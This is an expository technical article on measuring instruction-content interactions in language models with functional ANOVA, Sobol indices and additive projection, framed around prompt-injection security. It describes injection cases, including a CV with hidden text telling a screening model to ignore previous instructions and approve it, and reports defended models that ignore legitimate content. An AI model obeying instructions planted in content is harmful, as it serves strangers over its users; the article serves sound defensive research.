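# Detecting interactions between instructions and content in language models by variance decomposition

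## What is an interaction between an instruction and its content?

Variance decomposition is a family of statistical methods for measuring how much of the variation in a result comes from each input and how much comes from the way the inputs combine. In a large language model, an AI system that produces text, these methods can separate the effect of the instruction (what someone tells the model to do) from the effect of the content (the text the model works on). The interaction is the effect that comes from the combination of the two rather than from either alone. Security researchers have reason to care about interactions because the content often comes from strangers.

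A prompt is all the text given to a model, and it often has two parts, an instruction and content. The instruction specifies what the model should do. It comes from a trusted source, which can be the user, the application provider or both, according to *PIShield* (2025), which proposes a way to detect attacks. The content, which security papers mostly call "data", is the text the model works on, such as an email, a web page or another program's reply. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, write the model's output as M(s, d), where s is the trusted instruction and d is the untrusted data.

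The application designer divides the prompt into instruction and content, and the model has no built-in version of this division. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only predicts the next token, whichever part of the prompt the earlier tokens came from. So a sentence in the content can affect the model's output just as a sentence in the instruction does.

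In a prompt injection, text placed in the content gets the model to follow an attacker's instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system has the instruction "score whether this CV meets our requirements", and the CV is the content. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same case in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, with a line in the CV that tells the model to call the candidate the best fit for the position. They note that such a line may override the original instruction. If the override is complete, the output no longer depends on that instruction. Content may still influence the result in legitimate ways. According to *On Task, Off Track* (2026), untrusted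 content can supply information and even guidance on the task, but instructions inside it cannot authorise a departure from what the user asked for.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company and found hidden insertions in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the insertions contained no instruction, only extra material such as lists of skills in text the colour of the page. Zhang and colleagues count these as prompt injection too, but the narrower definition excludes them because the model still follows its instruction, though on false content.

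### The four-cell comparison

To compare effects, an experimenter needs to compute a number from the model's response to instruction I and content C. This number is the output score, f(I, C). For the recruiter, it could be the mark out of ten that the model gives the CV.

Now take two instructions, I and I′, and two contents, C and C′. They make four prompts, the four cells of a two-by-two table. Run the model on all four and compute

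f(I, C) − f(I′, C) − f(I, C′) + f(I′, C′)

If the result differs from zero, the instruction and the content interact. The formula is easier to read after regrouping:

[f(I, C) − f(I, C′)] − [f(I′, C) − f(I′, C′)]

The first bracket is the change in score from swapping the contents under instruction I, and the second is the change from the same swap under I′. When the two changes are equal, the comparison gives zero, and the effect of swapping the contents doesn't depend on the instruction. Regrouping the terms by content shows that the effect of swapping the instructions doesn't depend on the content either.

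Some invented marks show both cases.

| Instruction | First CV | Second CV | Gap between the CVs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score leniently | 8 (strong candidate) | 5 (weak candidate) | 3 |
| Score strictly | 6 (strong candidate) | 3 (weak candidate) | 3 |
| Score for a nursing post | 9 (nurse) | 2 (accountant) | 7 |
| Score for an accounting post | 3 (nurse) | 8 (accountant) | −5 |

With the lenient and strict instructions, the effects of instruction and CV are additive. The strong CV scores three points more than the weak one under either instruction, and leniency adds two points for either candidate. The comparison therefore gives 8 − 6 − 5 + 3 = 0. With the nursing and accounting posts, it gives 9 − 3 − 2 + 8 = 12, because how many points the nurse's CV is worth depends on which post the instruction names.

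The last two instructions both give a mean mark of 5.5, so an analyst who looked only at the means would conclude that the choice between them makes no difference, when it reverses the ranking of the candidates. Walter and Belo (2023) describe the same problem in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials where patients receive drug A, drug B, both or neither. They define interaction by the same four-term formula, applied to the response rates of the four groups, and warn that comparing averages can mislead when the effect of one treatment depends on the other.

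Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) interpret the comparison geometrically for machine-learning models in *How does this interaction affect me?*. The four prompts sit at the corners of a rectangle, and each corner has a post as tall as that prompt's score. If a flat board can rest on all four posts, the comparison is zero and the function on those corners is a sum of functions that each depend on one input. The interaction is larger the further the fourth post is from the board that rests on the other three.

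A single zero covers only the four prompts behind it. One of Tsang and colleagues' examples of an interacting function adds two numbers and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each input can be 0 or 1, the four results are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the comparison gives zero. If each can be −1 or 1, the results are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and it gives 2. For a model to be additive over a whole set of instructions and contents, every four-cell comparison in the set has to vanish. That condition is also enough. Fix one instruction I₀ and one content C₀ as reference points. If all the comparisons are zero, then

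f(I, C) = f(I, C₀) + [f(I₀, C) − f(I₀, C₀)]

The first term depends only on the instruction and the bracketed term only on the content, so the score is the sum of an instruction part and a content part. Functional ANOVA, the full decomposition, extends this idea from four cells to a large table of prompts. It measures how much of the variance in the scores cannot be explained by such a sum.

### Log-odds and model calls

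A mark out of ten is a coarse measure. Many experiments instead take the probability p that the model assigns to one answer, such as "yes" when asked whether to interview the candidate, and convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 1, 3 and 4 to about 73%, 95% and 98%. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so a shift of a given size is possible from any starting point.

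Whether an instruction and its content interact can depend on the scale used. Suppose that the model starts at 50%, that changing the instruction adds 1 to the log-odds and that changing the content adds 3. If the two changes together add 4, there is no interaction in log-odds. But the four probabilities are 50%, 73%, 95% and 98%, and the same formula applied to them gives 0.98 − 0.95 − 0.73 + 0.50 = −0.20. The model is the same in both calculations, but a given change in log-odds changes the probability less near 100%. Walter and Belo point out that, in general, a lack of interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another.

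The computation required is easiest to count in model calls, where one call is one run of the model on one prompt. A four-cell comparison needs at least four calls. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) describes a small experiment of this type, on word choices within a prompt rather than on instructions and contents. The prompt had three slots, each of which could hold either of two words. The experimenters ran all eight possible prompts and read the log-odds from the model's exact next-token scores, so they knew f completely without estimating it. If a service returns only text, p has to be estimated from repeated calls on the same prompt. Pairing 30 instructions with 30 contents takes 900 calls even before any repetition.

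### Ordinary work needs both inputs

Useful models show interactions even when there is no attacker, so a nonzero interaction is not in itself a warning. Take two questions, "Does this report mention Lisbon?" and "Does this report mention Oslo?", and two reports, one mentioning only Lisbon and the other only Oslo. The correct answer to the first question is yes for the Lisbon report and no for the Oslo report, and the answers to the second are reversed. An additive model cannot give all four answers. If the Lisbon report raises the log-odds of "yes" relative to the Oslo report under the first question, it must raise them by the same amount under the second, where the correct answers require it to lower them. Using a document to answer a question about it is therefore an interaction between instruction and content.

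Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, measured something close to this. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If the model kept each fact in a single store and found some formats harder than others, the logarithm of its probability of answering correctly (adjusted for guessing) would be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. They rejected this additive model at every stage of training they examined. In the finished model, the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance, a sizeable share given that recalling facts is among the simplest tasks a language model does. The facts came from the model's memory and not from a document in the prompt, so the figure doesn't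 estimate the interaction for untrusted content.

Sometimes the correct treatment of a sentence depends on the instruction. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary, the model should treat the line as part of the document's content, but if the user asks the model to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. A model that handles both requests properly will show a strong interaction between request and document, and a model that treats the line the same way in both cases gets one of them wrong.

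Pushing the influence of suspicious content towards zero is not safe either. Hermon and colleagues built 1,168 test cases in which a model's output shows whether it followed an inserted sentence, processed it as content or ignored it. In one, the instruction is to list all the universities in a text, and the inserted sentence asks what state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the sentence, one that adds Stanford to its list has processed it correctly, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. The two most secure models in the study, both trained with a defence called SecAlign, followed the inserted sentences in only 0.7% of cases but ignored them in 26% and 29%. If the study had counted only successful attacks, those omissions would have looked like good behaviour.

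### Two meanings of "detect"

People who speak of detecting interactions or injections can have either of two jobs in mind, and they call for different evidence.

One task is to measure a model's behaviour over many prompts. The experimenter chooses the instructions and contents, runs the combinations, and gets a result that describes the model on the whole set of prompts rather than on any individual prompt, for instance that combinations account for a fifth of the variance. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* takes this approach, although it does not use variance decomposition. It defines a formal measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, and a version that can be calculated from the model's outputs. Such measures are useful for comparing models or checking whether a defence has changed anything.

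The other job is to flag a suspicious prompt while a system is running. Zhang and colleagues use "detection" to mean deciding whether a given piece of data contains an injection, and "localization" to mean finding the words responsible. *PIShield* is one such detector. Errors matter more here because each one affects a particular document. Wang and colleagues observe that detectors tend to reject harmless inputs, which makes the whole system less useful. The résumé figures give a sense of how low the false-alarm rate has to be. If 1% of résumés contain hidden insertions, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will raise about as many false alarms as there are real cases.

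Variance decomposition fits the first job well. It is harder to use for the second, because a live prompt supplies only one instruction and one content, which fill one cell of the table, and computing an interaction takes at least four. The defender must therefore invent an alternative instruction and an alternative content and make at least three more model calls. The result will depend partly on which alternatives the defender picked.

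## How does functional ANOVA separate the instruction, the content and their combination?

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a table of output scores into an overall mean, an effect for each instruction, an effect for each content and a remainder for each combination of the two, which is their interaction.

Suppose a model receives a document and an instruction either to summarise it or to translate it. The document comes in a clean version and an injected version, which has an extra sentence telling the model to recommend a certain website. The output score is the log-odds that the reply recommends the site. Here are some invented scores:

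| Instruction | Clean document | Injected document | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Translate | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Column mean | −4 | 0 | −2 |

When the document is clean, the probability that the model recommends the site is about 2% (log-odds of −4) with either instruction. With the injected document, it is 88% for summarising and 12% for translating.

The mean of all four scores is −2. The summarise row averages −1, which is one point above the overall mean, so the main effect of "summarise" is +1 and that of "translate" is −1. In the same way, the clean document has a main effect of −2 and the injected one +2. For the injected document under "summarise", the mean and the two effects add up to −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. The actual score is 2, so the interaction is +1.

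| Prompt | Score | Mean | Instruction effect | Content effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise, clean | −4 | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Summarise, injected | 2 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Translate, clean | −4 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Translate, injected | −2 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

Each of the last three columns averages zero, so its variance is the average of its squared entries. This is 1 for the instruction, 4 for the content and 1 for the interaction. The three variances add up to 6, the variance of the scores, so the content accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and the instruction and the interaction for one-sixth each.

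The four-cell comparison for this table gives 2 − (−2) − (−4) + (−4) = 4, and each interaction entry has an absolute value one quarter of that. This ratio always holds in a two-by-two table with equal weights, so functional ANOVA and the four-cell comparison give the same information about the interaction, but functional ANOVA also provides a scale for judging it.

"Summarise" has an effect of +1 even on the clean document, where the two instructions give identical scores, because the effect is an average over both documents. The interaction of −1 cancels it for the clean one. Effects can also be measured from a single baseline cell instead of the overall average. Starting from "translate, clean", summarising adds nothing, injection adds 2, and the two together add a further 4. Starting from "summarise, clean", injection adds 6, and switching to "translate" as well takes 4 away. All three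 decompositions reproduce the four scores exactly, but they give different effects for the injection.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, study this ambiguity in statistical models built from main effects and interactions. An analyst can move amounts from one term to another without altering a single prediction, and so reach contradictory interpretations of the same model. Their remedy is to count as interaction only the variance that main effects cannot explain. To get there, subtract the mean of each row of the interaction table from that row and add it to the instruction's main effect, then do the same with columns and the content's main effect. When every row and column averages zero, the result is the functional ANOVA. (With the interaction dropped, what remains is the additive function closest to the scores in squared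 error.)

### Why the variances add

The same recipe works for any number of instructions and contents. Choose a probability distribution over instructions and another over contents, and draw I and C independently, so that knowing the instruction reveals nothing about which content comes with it. Write E for an average over these draws, and E[… | I] for an average over contents with the instruction held fixed. Then

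mean = E[f(I, C)]

f_I(I) = E[f(I, C) | I] − mean

f_C(C) = E[f(I, C) | C] − mean

f_IC(I, C) = f(I, C) − mean − f_I(I) − f_C(C)

Rearranging the last line gives f = mean + f_I + f_C + f_IC. This identity holds for any model whose scores have finite variance, regardless of how the model works.

The variances add because the components are uncorrelated. Each main effect is a set of averages minus their own mean, so it averages zero. Since I and C are independent, the average of f_I × f_C equals the product of the two averages, which is zero, so the main effects are uncorrelated.

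For a fixed instruction, the score f averages to mean + f_I(I) over contents, and the definition of f_IC subtracts exactly that amount. It also subtracts f_C, which averages zero over contents because independence gives every instruction the same mix of them. The interaction f_IC therefore averages zero in each row of the table. Since f_I is constant within a row, f_I × f_IC also averages zero, and the same argument applied to columns shows that f_C × f_IC does too. Statisticians call two parts orthogonal when their product averages zero.

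Now square f − mean and average. The result contains the squares of the three parts and their cross-products, and every cross-product averages zero. What is left is

Var(f) = Var(f_I) + Var(f_C) + Var(f_IC)

The argument assumes in two places that instructions and content are independent. If injected documents arrived mostly with requests for summaries, the "summarise" row would have a high average partly because of its documents, and the cross-products would no longer have a mean of zero. Dependent inputs need a weaker condition, which *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) calls hierarchical orthogonality. It requires each term to be uncorrelated only with functions of a proper subset of its own inputs.

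Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie on finite tables. The lecture slides *Understanding functions by sampling, part I* (2012) give an example with twelve potato yields in three rows and four columns, with a mean of 123. Squaring and averaging the effects on the slide gives 48% of the variance to the rows, 32% to the columns and 20% to the interaction.

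Owen credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending ANOVA from tables to functions in 1948. Hoeffding's aim in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* was to find how certain averages computed from a sample behave as the sample grows. The Soviet mathematician Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 by expanding a function into a sum of simple building blocks and grouping those that involve the same inputs.

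### Sobol indices

Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol indices. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the decomposition and gave a way to estimate the sensitivity of a function to any group of its inputs by random sampling. The paper appeared in English in 1993. For an instruction and a content there are three indices:

S_I = Var(f_I) / Var(f)

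S_C = Var(f_C) / Var(f)

S_IC = Var(f_IC) / Var(f)

The first-order indices S_I and S_C and the interaction share S_IC add up to 1. An input's total index is the sum of all terms that involve it. For the instruction, this is T_I = S_I + S_IC = 1 − S_C.

In *sensobol*, a guide to software for computing these indices, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) explain a first-order index as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix the input. This matches the summarise/translate table. With the document fixed at the clean version, the two scores are −4 and −4, with a variance of 0. With it fixed at the injected version, they are 2 and −2, with a variance of 4. The average of these variances is 2, compared with the original 6, so fixing the document removes two-thirds of the variance, which is S_C. The remaining third is the total index of the instruction, since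 only the instruction still varies.

The instruction thus has a first-order index of 1/6 and a total index of 1/3, and the content has 2/3 and 5/6. The two indices differ by 1/6 for both inputs because the inputs share one interaction. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, identifies the extreme values as the most informative. If an input's total index is zero, the output does not depend on that input. An input whose first-order index is zero can still affect the output through the interaction, as the exclusive-or case below shows.

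Functional ANOVA can be applied to text inputs such as instructions, emails and web pages. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, state the two-part decomposition for inputs of any type that can have a probability distribution, whether they are two single inputs or two groups of inputs. The words within an email depend heavily on one another, which would be a problem if each word were a separate input. Drawing whole emails avoids this, because only the email and the instruction then need to be independent.

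Treating the content as one block hides interactions within it. If two sentences in an email have an effect only when both are present, that effect counts towards the content's main effect and not towards S_IC, which measures only interactions between the instruction and the content.

### When neither input has an effect of its own

As an extreme case, take the two questions and two reports about Lisbon and Oslo from the previous section. Suppose the model answers all four combinations correctly and with equal confidence, with log-odds of "yes" equal to 3 when the question and report match and −3 when they don't.

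| Question | Lisbon report | Oslo report | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it mention Lisbon? | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Does it mention Oslo? | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Column mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row and column averages zero, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance of 9. S_IC is 1, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. This pattern is called exclusive-or, in which the output depends on whether two inputs differ and can't be predicted from either one alone. Sobol′ gives a similar example from chemistry, where the amounts of two elements may each have a small index and their combination a large one, because the important compounds contain both.

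Lengerich and colleagues point out that other logical combinations are exclusive-or with main effects added. This matters for security because a cautious model and a gullible one can have the same variance shares. For example, an instruction may or may not ask the model to forward a file, and a document may or may not contain the same request. The score is 1 if the model forwards the file and 0 if it doesn't. A cautious model forwards the file only when both ask for it, so its four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A gullible model forwards it when either asks, so its scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. In both cases, the main effects and interaction entries are all ±1/4, so the instruction, the content and their interaction each account for a third of the variance.

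The two models have identical indices, yet only the gullible model obeys a stranger's document without the user's consent. Their interaction entries have opposite signs, and squaring removes this difference. Their means also differ, at 1/4 and 3/4. To learn how a model responds to injected text, an analyst has to look at the signed effects in the table as well as the shares.

### More parts and longer outputs

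Many prompts have more than two parts, such as a system message from the developer, a request from the user and a retrieved document. In Owen's general recursive rule, the term for a set of parts is the average of f over all the inputs outside the set, minus the terms for every smaller set within it, including the mean. Three parts produce three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. With k parts there are 2^k − 1 terms besides the mean, one for each non-empty set of parts. Puy and colleagues note that ten inputs give 1,023 terms, of which 45 are pairwise interactions.

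Grouping parts of the prompt reduces the number of indices from seven to three, and they still add up to 1. If the system message and the request together form the instruction, the instruction's first-order index includes both of their main effects and the interaction between them. The instruction-content interaction includes every term that involves the document and at least one of the other two parts.

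Many of the terms may be tiny. For example, Sobol′ computes the indices for a function of eight inputs, the product of eight simple factors, in which two inputs matter much more than the rest. Each of those two has a first-order index of 0.329, their interaction has an index of 0.110, and no three-way interaction has an index above 0.002.

It would be risky to assume the same of language models. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that a conference runs from January to March, for example, and asked when an equally long one starting in May would end. They varied the three months independently, kept the rest of the prompt fixed and split the results into a mean and seven terms. The correct answer is the third month plus the gap between the first two, counted round the calendar. If all twelve months are equally likely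 in each position, knowing any two of the three leaves all twelve answers equally likely. A score that depended only on the answer month would therefore have all its variance in the three-way term, and an analysis limited to single months and pairs would detect none of it.

Arora and colleagues decomposed activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes internally, rather than a single score. The decomposition works unchanged on each number in the list. Gamboa and colleagues get one index for the whole list by adding up the variances due to an input across all the numbers and dividing by the sum of the total variances. Arora and colleagues compute the same ratio from the average squared lengths of the vectors and call it the "energy fraction". *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a two-way version to split a model's internal states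 into the effect of the task, the effect of the current token and their interaction.

Reducing a vector to one number before decomposing its variance can hide an input's effect. In an example from Gamboa and colleagues, one input sets a point's distance from the origin and the other sets its direction. The indices for the whole vector are about 0.52 for distance, 0.36 for direction and, by subtraction, 0.12 for their interaction. When only the vector's squared length is decomposed, the index for direction is exactly zero.

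A weakness of vector indices is that they depend on the units of each coordinate. Suppose an output has two coordinates, each driven by a different input of equal variance, so both inputs have an index of 0.5. Multiplying the first coordinate by three raises its input's index to 0.9, although the system itself has not changed. Gamboa and colleagues prove that their index stays the same when the whole output is rotated or rescaled, and that among indices with fixed coordinate weights, only the equally weighted one stays the same under every rotation. This is a good reason to use it when the axes have no special meaning, as may be the case inside a model, but a weaker reason when the output is a list of separate scores with different units.

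### An index belongs to a set of prompts

The shares in the summarise/translate table apply when half the documents are injected. In the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, about 1% of résumés had hidden insertions. The next table keeps the four scores and the even split between instructions, and changes only the proportion of injected documents.

| Injected documents | Instruction share | Content share | Interaction share | Total variance |
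| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 78.3% | 19.6% | 1.84 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 6.00 |
| 90% | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 5.04 |

The model behaves identically in every row, but the instruction goes from irrelevant to dominant. The instruction affects the score only when the document is injected, so its average effect grows with the number of injected documents. The interaction share is slightly higher at 1% than at 50%, even though the variance of the interaction falls from 1 at 50% to 0.04 at 1%. A share can rise because the other components shrink faster, which is a reason to report the total variance next to it.

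Reweighting the reports changes the variance shares even in the Lisbon and Oslo table, which started as a pure interaction. If nine reports out of ten are about Lisbon, the answer is usually "yes" to the Lisbon question and "no" to the Oslo question. The instruction's main effect then accounts for 64% of the variance, and the interaction share drops from 100% to 36%.

Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects are meaningful only relative to a data distribution, and that the right one is the distribution the data come from. Since nobody knows it exactly, they consider weighting all combinations equally, using the frequencies in a dataset, and smoothing those frequencies. The choice is less obvious for prompt injection than for ordinary data, because attackers decide how many injected documents arrive and can change that number. A test with half its documents injected makes the effects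 of injections easier to study, but its variance shares are not estimates for an ordinary inbox.

Like the four-cell comparison, the shares depend on the scale of the output score. If we convert the four original log-odds to probabilities and keep the equal weights, the interaction share rises from 17% to 28%. Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga (2018), in *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection*, show that a cut-off can have a similar effect. Their example function adds one input to twice another, over a square of possible values. Its first-order indices are 1/5 and 4/5, which sum to 1, so the function is additive. An interaction appears once they replace all results above a cut-off with zero.

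Chance also adds variance when the score comes from a single reply, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. Iooss, Ribatet and Marrel (2008), in *Global sensitivity analysis of stochastic computer models with joint metamodels*, handle random computer simulations by treating the randomness as one more input. The total variance is then the variance of the cell averages plus the average variance within a cell. Suppose each reply in the summarise/translate example scores 1 if it recommends the site and 0 if it doesn't. Chance then accounts for 32% of the variance, and the interaction share falls from the 28% found for the probabilities to 19%.

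An index applies to one version of a model. Elhelo and colleagues, for example, found that the interaction between facts and question formats grew during training.

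## What does projecting a model onto an additive one reveal?

Removing the interaction from every score in a functional ANOVA leaves the additive projection, the additive function closest to the model's scores. If the projected scores give answers as accurate as the original scores do, the model's accuracy didn't depend on the interaction. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) uses this idea to test classifiers that label an image together with its text, such as a captioned photo. The test is called empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP).

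Researchers usually looked for interactions by training one model that could combine image and text and one that could not, then crediting interactions if the first did better. Hessel and Lee object that such differences are often small and can come from the training settings, the random seed or the number of models tried. EMAP instead compares a trained model with an additive version of itself.

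### The calculation

Start with N texts, each with its own image. Run the classifier on all N × N combinations, including the mismatched ones. Average each text's scores over all the images and each image's scores over all the texts, and compute the grand mean of the whole table. The projected score for text i and image j is then

f̂(i, j) = mean for text i + mean for image j − grand mean

Hessel and Lee adapted this from a general method that Giles Hooker published in 2004. One equation in their paper adds the grand mean, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract it. A classifier with several classes has a score for each class, and the calculation applies to each score separately.

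Their worked example has three texts and three images. The scores are log-odds of "yes", and the real pairs lie on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column mean | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Projection changes the first pair's score from −1.3 to −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, the second's from 3.0 to 2.1, and the third's from 0.7 to 0.5. No real pair changes sign, so the classifier gives the same three answers as before, even though the interaction accounts for 34% of the variance in the nine scores. The only answer that flips is for a mismatched pair, text 3 with image 2, whose score rises from −0.1 to about 1.0.

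### Why no other additive fit is closer

Let g be any other additive function, and split its error into two parts:

f − g = (f − f̂) + (f̂ − g)

The first bracket is the interaction. The second is a difference between two additive functions, so it is a text-only part plus an image-only part. The interaction is uncorrelated with both parts, for the same reason that the variances add in functional ANOVA, so the cross-product vanishes when we square and average:

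mean of (f − g)² = mean of (f − f̂)² + mean of (f̂ − g)²

The last term is zero only if g equals f̂, so the projection is the unique best fit. Its mean squared error is the variance of the interaction, so the interaction share is the fraction of the variance that no additive function can reproduce.

Hessel and Lee prove the same result with calculus. They set the derivatives of the squared error to zero, which forces the fit to match the original total of every row and column. One can still add a constant to all the text parts and subtract it from all the image parts without changing their sums.

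The proof has to use the error over the whole table because, on the N real pairs alone, an additive function can match every score by giving each text the score of its own pair and each image zero. Only the mismatched pairs can reveal an interaction. This is a problem when some of those pairs make little sense, as the later section on correlated inputs discusses.

### What the classifiers lost

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on an artificial task that requires an interaction. They generated pairs of random vectors, one standing in for the image and one for the text, and labeled each pair by whether its dot product was positive. Neither vector alone predicts the label. A classifier able to multiply features scored 99.6%, and its additive projection scored 49.4%, about chance. A linear model, which is already additive, scored 52.8% both before and after projection.

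Hessel and Lee then tested LXMERT, a neural network pretrained on images and text together, on VQA2 and GQA, two collections of questions about images whose designers had balanced them so that models using only one input would do poorly. Projection cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The projections still did better than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%. But models given only the question reach about the same accuracy as the projections, so much of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing based on the question's wording.

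Projection had surprisingly little effect on tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or predicting which of two Reddit posts would be more popular. On six of the seven, it changed performance by 0.4 points or less. In one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model scored 76.1%, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9%, and the better model's projection scored 80.7%. Nearly all of the gain of almost five points therefore came from making better use of the text and the image separately, although the usual comparison of the two models would attribute it to interactions.

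The exception was a task about how a tweet's image relates to its words. The model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

Projection could change many answers but cause only a small loss if the changes cancel out. Hessel and Lee checked this by counting how often a model and its projection chose the same label. On the six tasks without a loss, the two agreed more than 95% of the time. On the seventh, projection changed 14.5% of the labels, while retraining the same model from a different random seed changed 24.5%. These were small classifiers from 2020, so the results don't show how much today's language models rely on interactions.

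### Interaction share and accuracy loss

The interaction share can be large while the accuracy loss is small, or the reverse. The share depends on how far projection moves the scores relative to their overall spread, while the loss depends on how many answers cross a threshold and in which direction.

The cautious model from the previous section forwards a file only when the instruction and the document both contain a request to forward it. Interaction accounts for a third of the variance in its scores. Projection changes the scores from 0, 0, 0 and 1 to −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, but a cut-off of 1/2 still gives the same decisions. Hessel and Lee note that an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two yes-or-no inputs, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. But when each input had three yes-or-no features, they sampled more than five million random logical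 rules and found none that an additive score fitted perfectly.

The reverse case can be shown with invented log-odds of "yes". Suppose "yes" is correct wherever the score is positive and "no" wherever it is negative.

| Instruction | Content 1 | Content 2 | Content 3 | Content 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | −10 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 10 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

The interaction share is only 1%, because the first two contents produce nearly all the variance. But projection sets the scores for the last two contents to zero. The model then answers half of the prompts at chance, so its expected accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. An experimenter who looked only at the share might dismiss an interaction that determines half of the answers.

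A model can also learn interactions between its inputs that are unrelated to the correct answer. Projection may then change the model's scores a great deal without changing its accuracy, so an accuracy test detects only the interactions that help or harm performance on the chosen task.

### From captions to instructions

In their conclusion, Hessel and Lee suggest using the method on tasks with two pieces of text, such as judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They did not test this, so applying the method to prompts extends their work.

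The steps carry over easily. Choose a set of instructions, a set of contents (the two sets can differ in size) and an output score. Run the model on every pairing, which is the expensive part. Then compute

f̂(I, C) = mean for instruction I + mean for content C − grand mean

The residual f − f̂ is the interaction for that prompt. If each prompt has a known correct answer, the experimenter can also convert both sets of scores into answers and compare their accuracy.

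An image classifier outputs a fixed list of class scores, but a language model outputs text, so the experimenter has to choose what number to compute from that text. If the number comes from a single sampled reply, part of the residual is due to chance.

Another difference is that a dataset of captioned photos has as many captions as photos, while a deployed application may have one instruction and thousands of documents. With a single instruction, each content's mean is its own score, so the projection equals the original table and every residual is zero. The experimenter must therefore write alternative instructions.

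The accuracy test is also much less useful here. An additive classifier was a serious alternative to a more complicated one for tweets, but an additive model cannot adequately approximate a language model answering questions about documents, as the Lisbon and Oslo reports showed. A large loss of accuracy is therefore normal even without an injection. The residuals are more useful because they show which combinations depart from the additive pattern and in which direction.

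### Residuals for a single prompt

A large residual on one prompt may not be a reliable warning about that prompt. Hessel and Lee allow that EMAP can pick out individual cases where the interaction changes the model's answer, but they caution that a model's behaviour on single cases is hard to interpret. One of their examples is a tweet with an off-centre picture of a dog with eyebrows. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model needed the caption to make sense of the picture because the dog is off-centre.

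Another difficulty is that a prompt's residual depends on the other prompts in the table, as their three-by-three table shows. The first pair has a residual of −1.3 − (−0.8) = −0.5. If we leave out the third text and the third image, the row mean becomes −0.5, the column mean −0.25 and the grand mean 0.7. The projected score is then −1.45 and the residual is +0.15. The residual has changed sign even though the classifier's score for the pair is still −1.3. A threshold set on one table may therefore not suit another.

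*MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for inspecting models with several kinds of input, uses calculus instead of the comparison set. It measures how the effect of a small change in one input varies with a small change in the other, which is the four-cell comparison with very small steps. The result is zero for an additive model. Given the word "birds" in a caption, the method can highlight the birds in the image. In a study with three people per condition, adding these highlights raised participants' success at predicting LXMERT's answers from 55% to 65%. But the calculation needs access to the inside of the model, and it describes slight changes near one input, whereas swapping one email for another is a much larger change.

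### InterSHAP

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, wanted a measure that works on single cases and doesn't depend on accuracy. Their score, InterSHAP, requires four versions of each case: one with both inputs, one with each input alone and one with neither. A mask takes the place of any missing input. Writing ∅ for a masked input, the definition for an instruction and a content comes down to three quantities:

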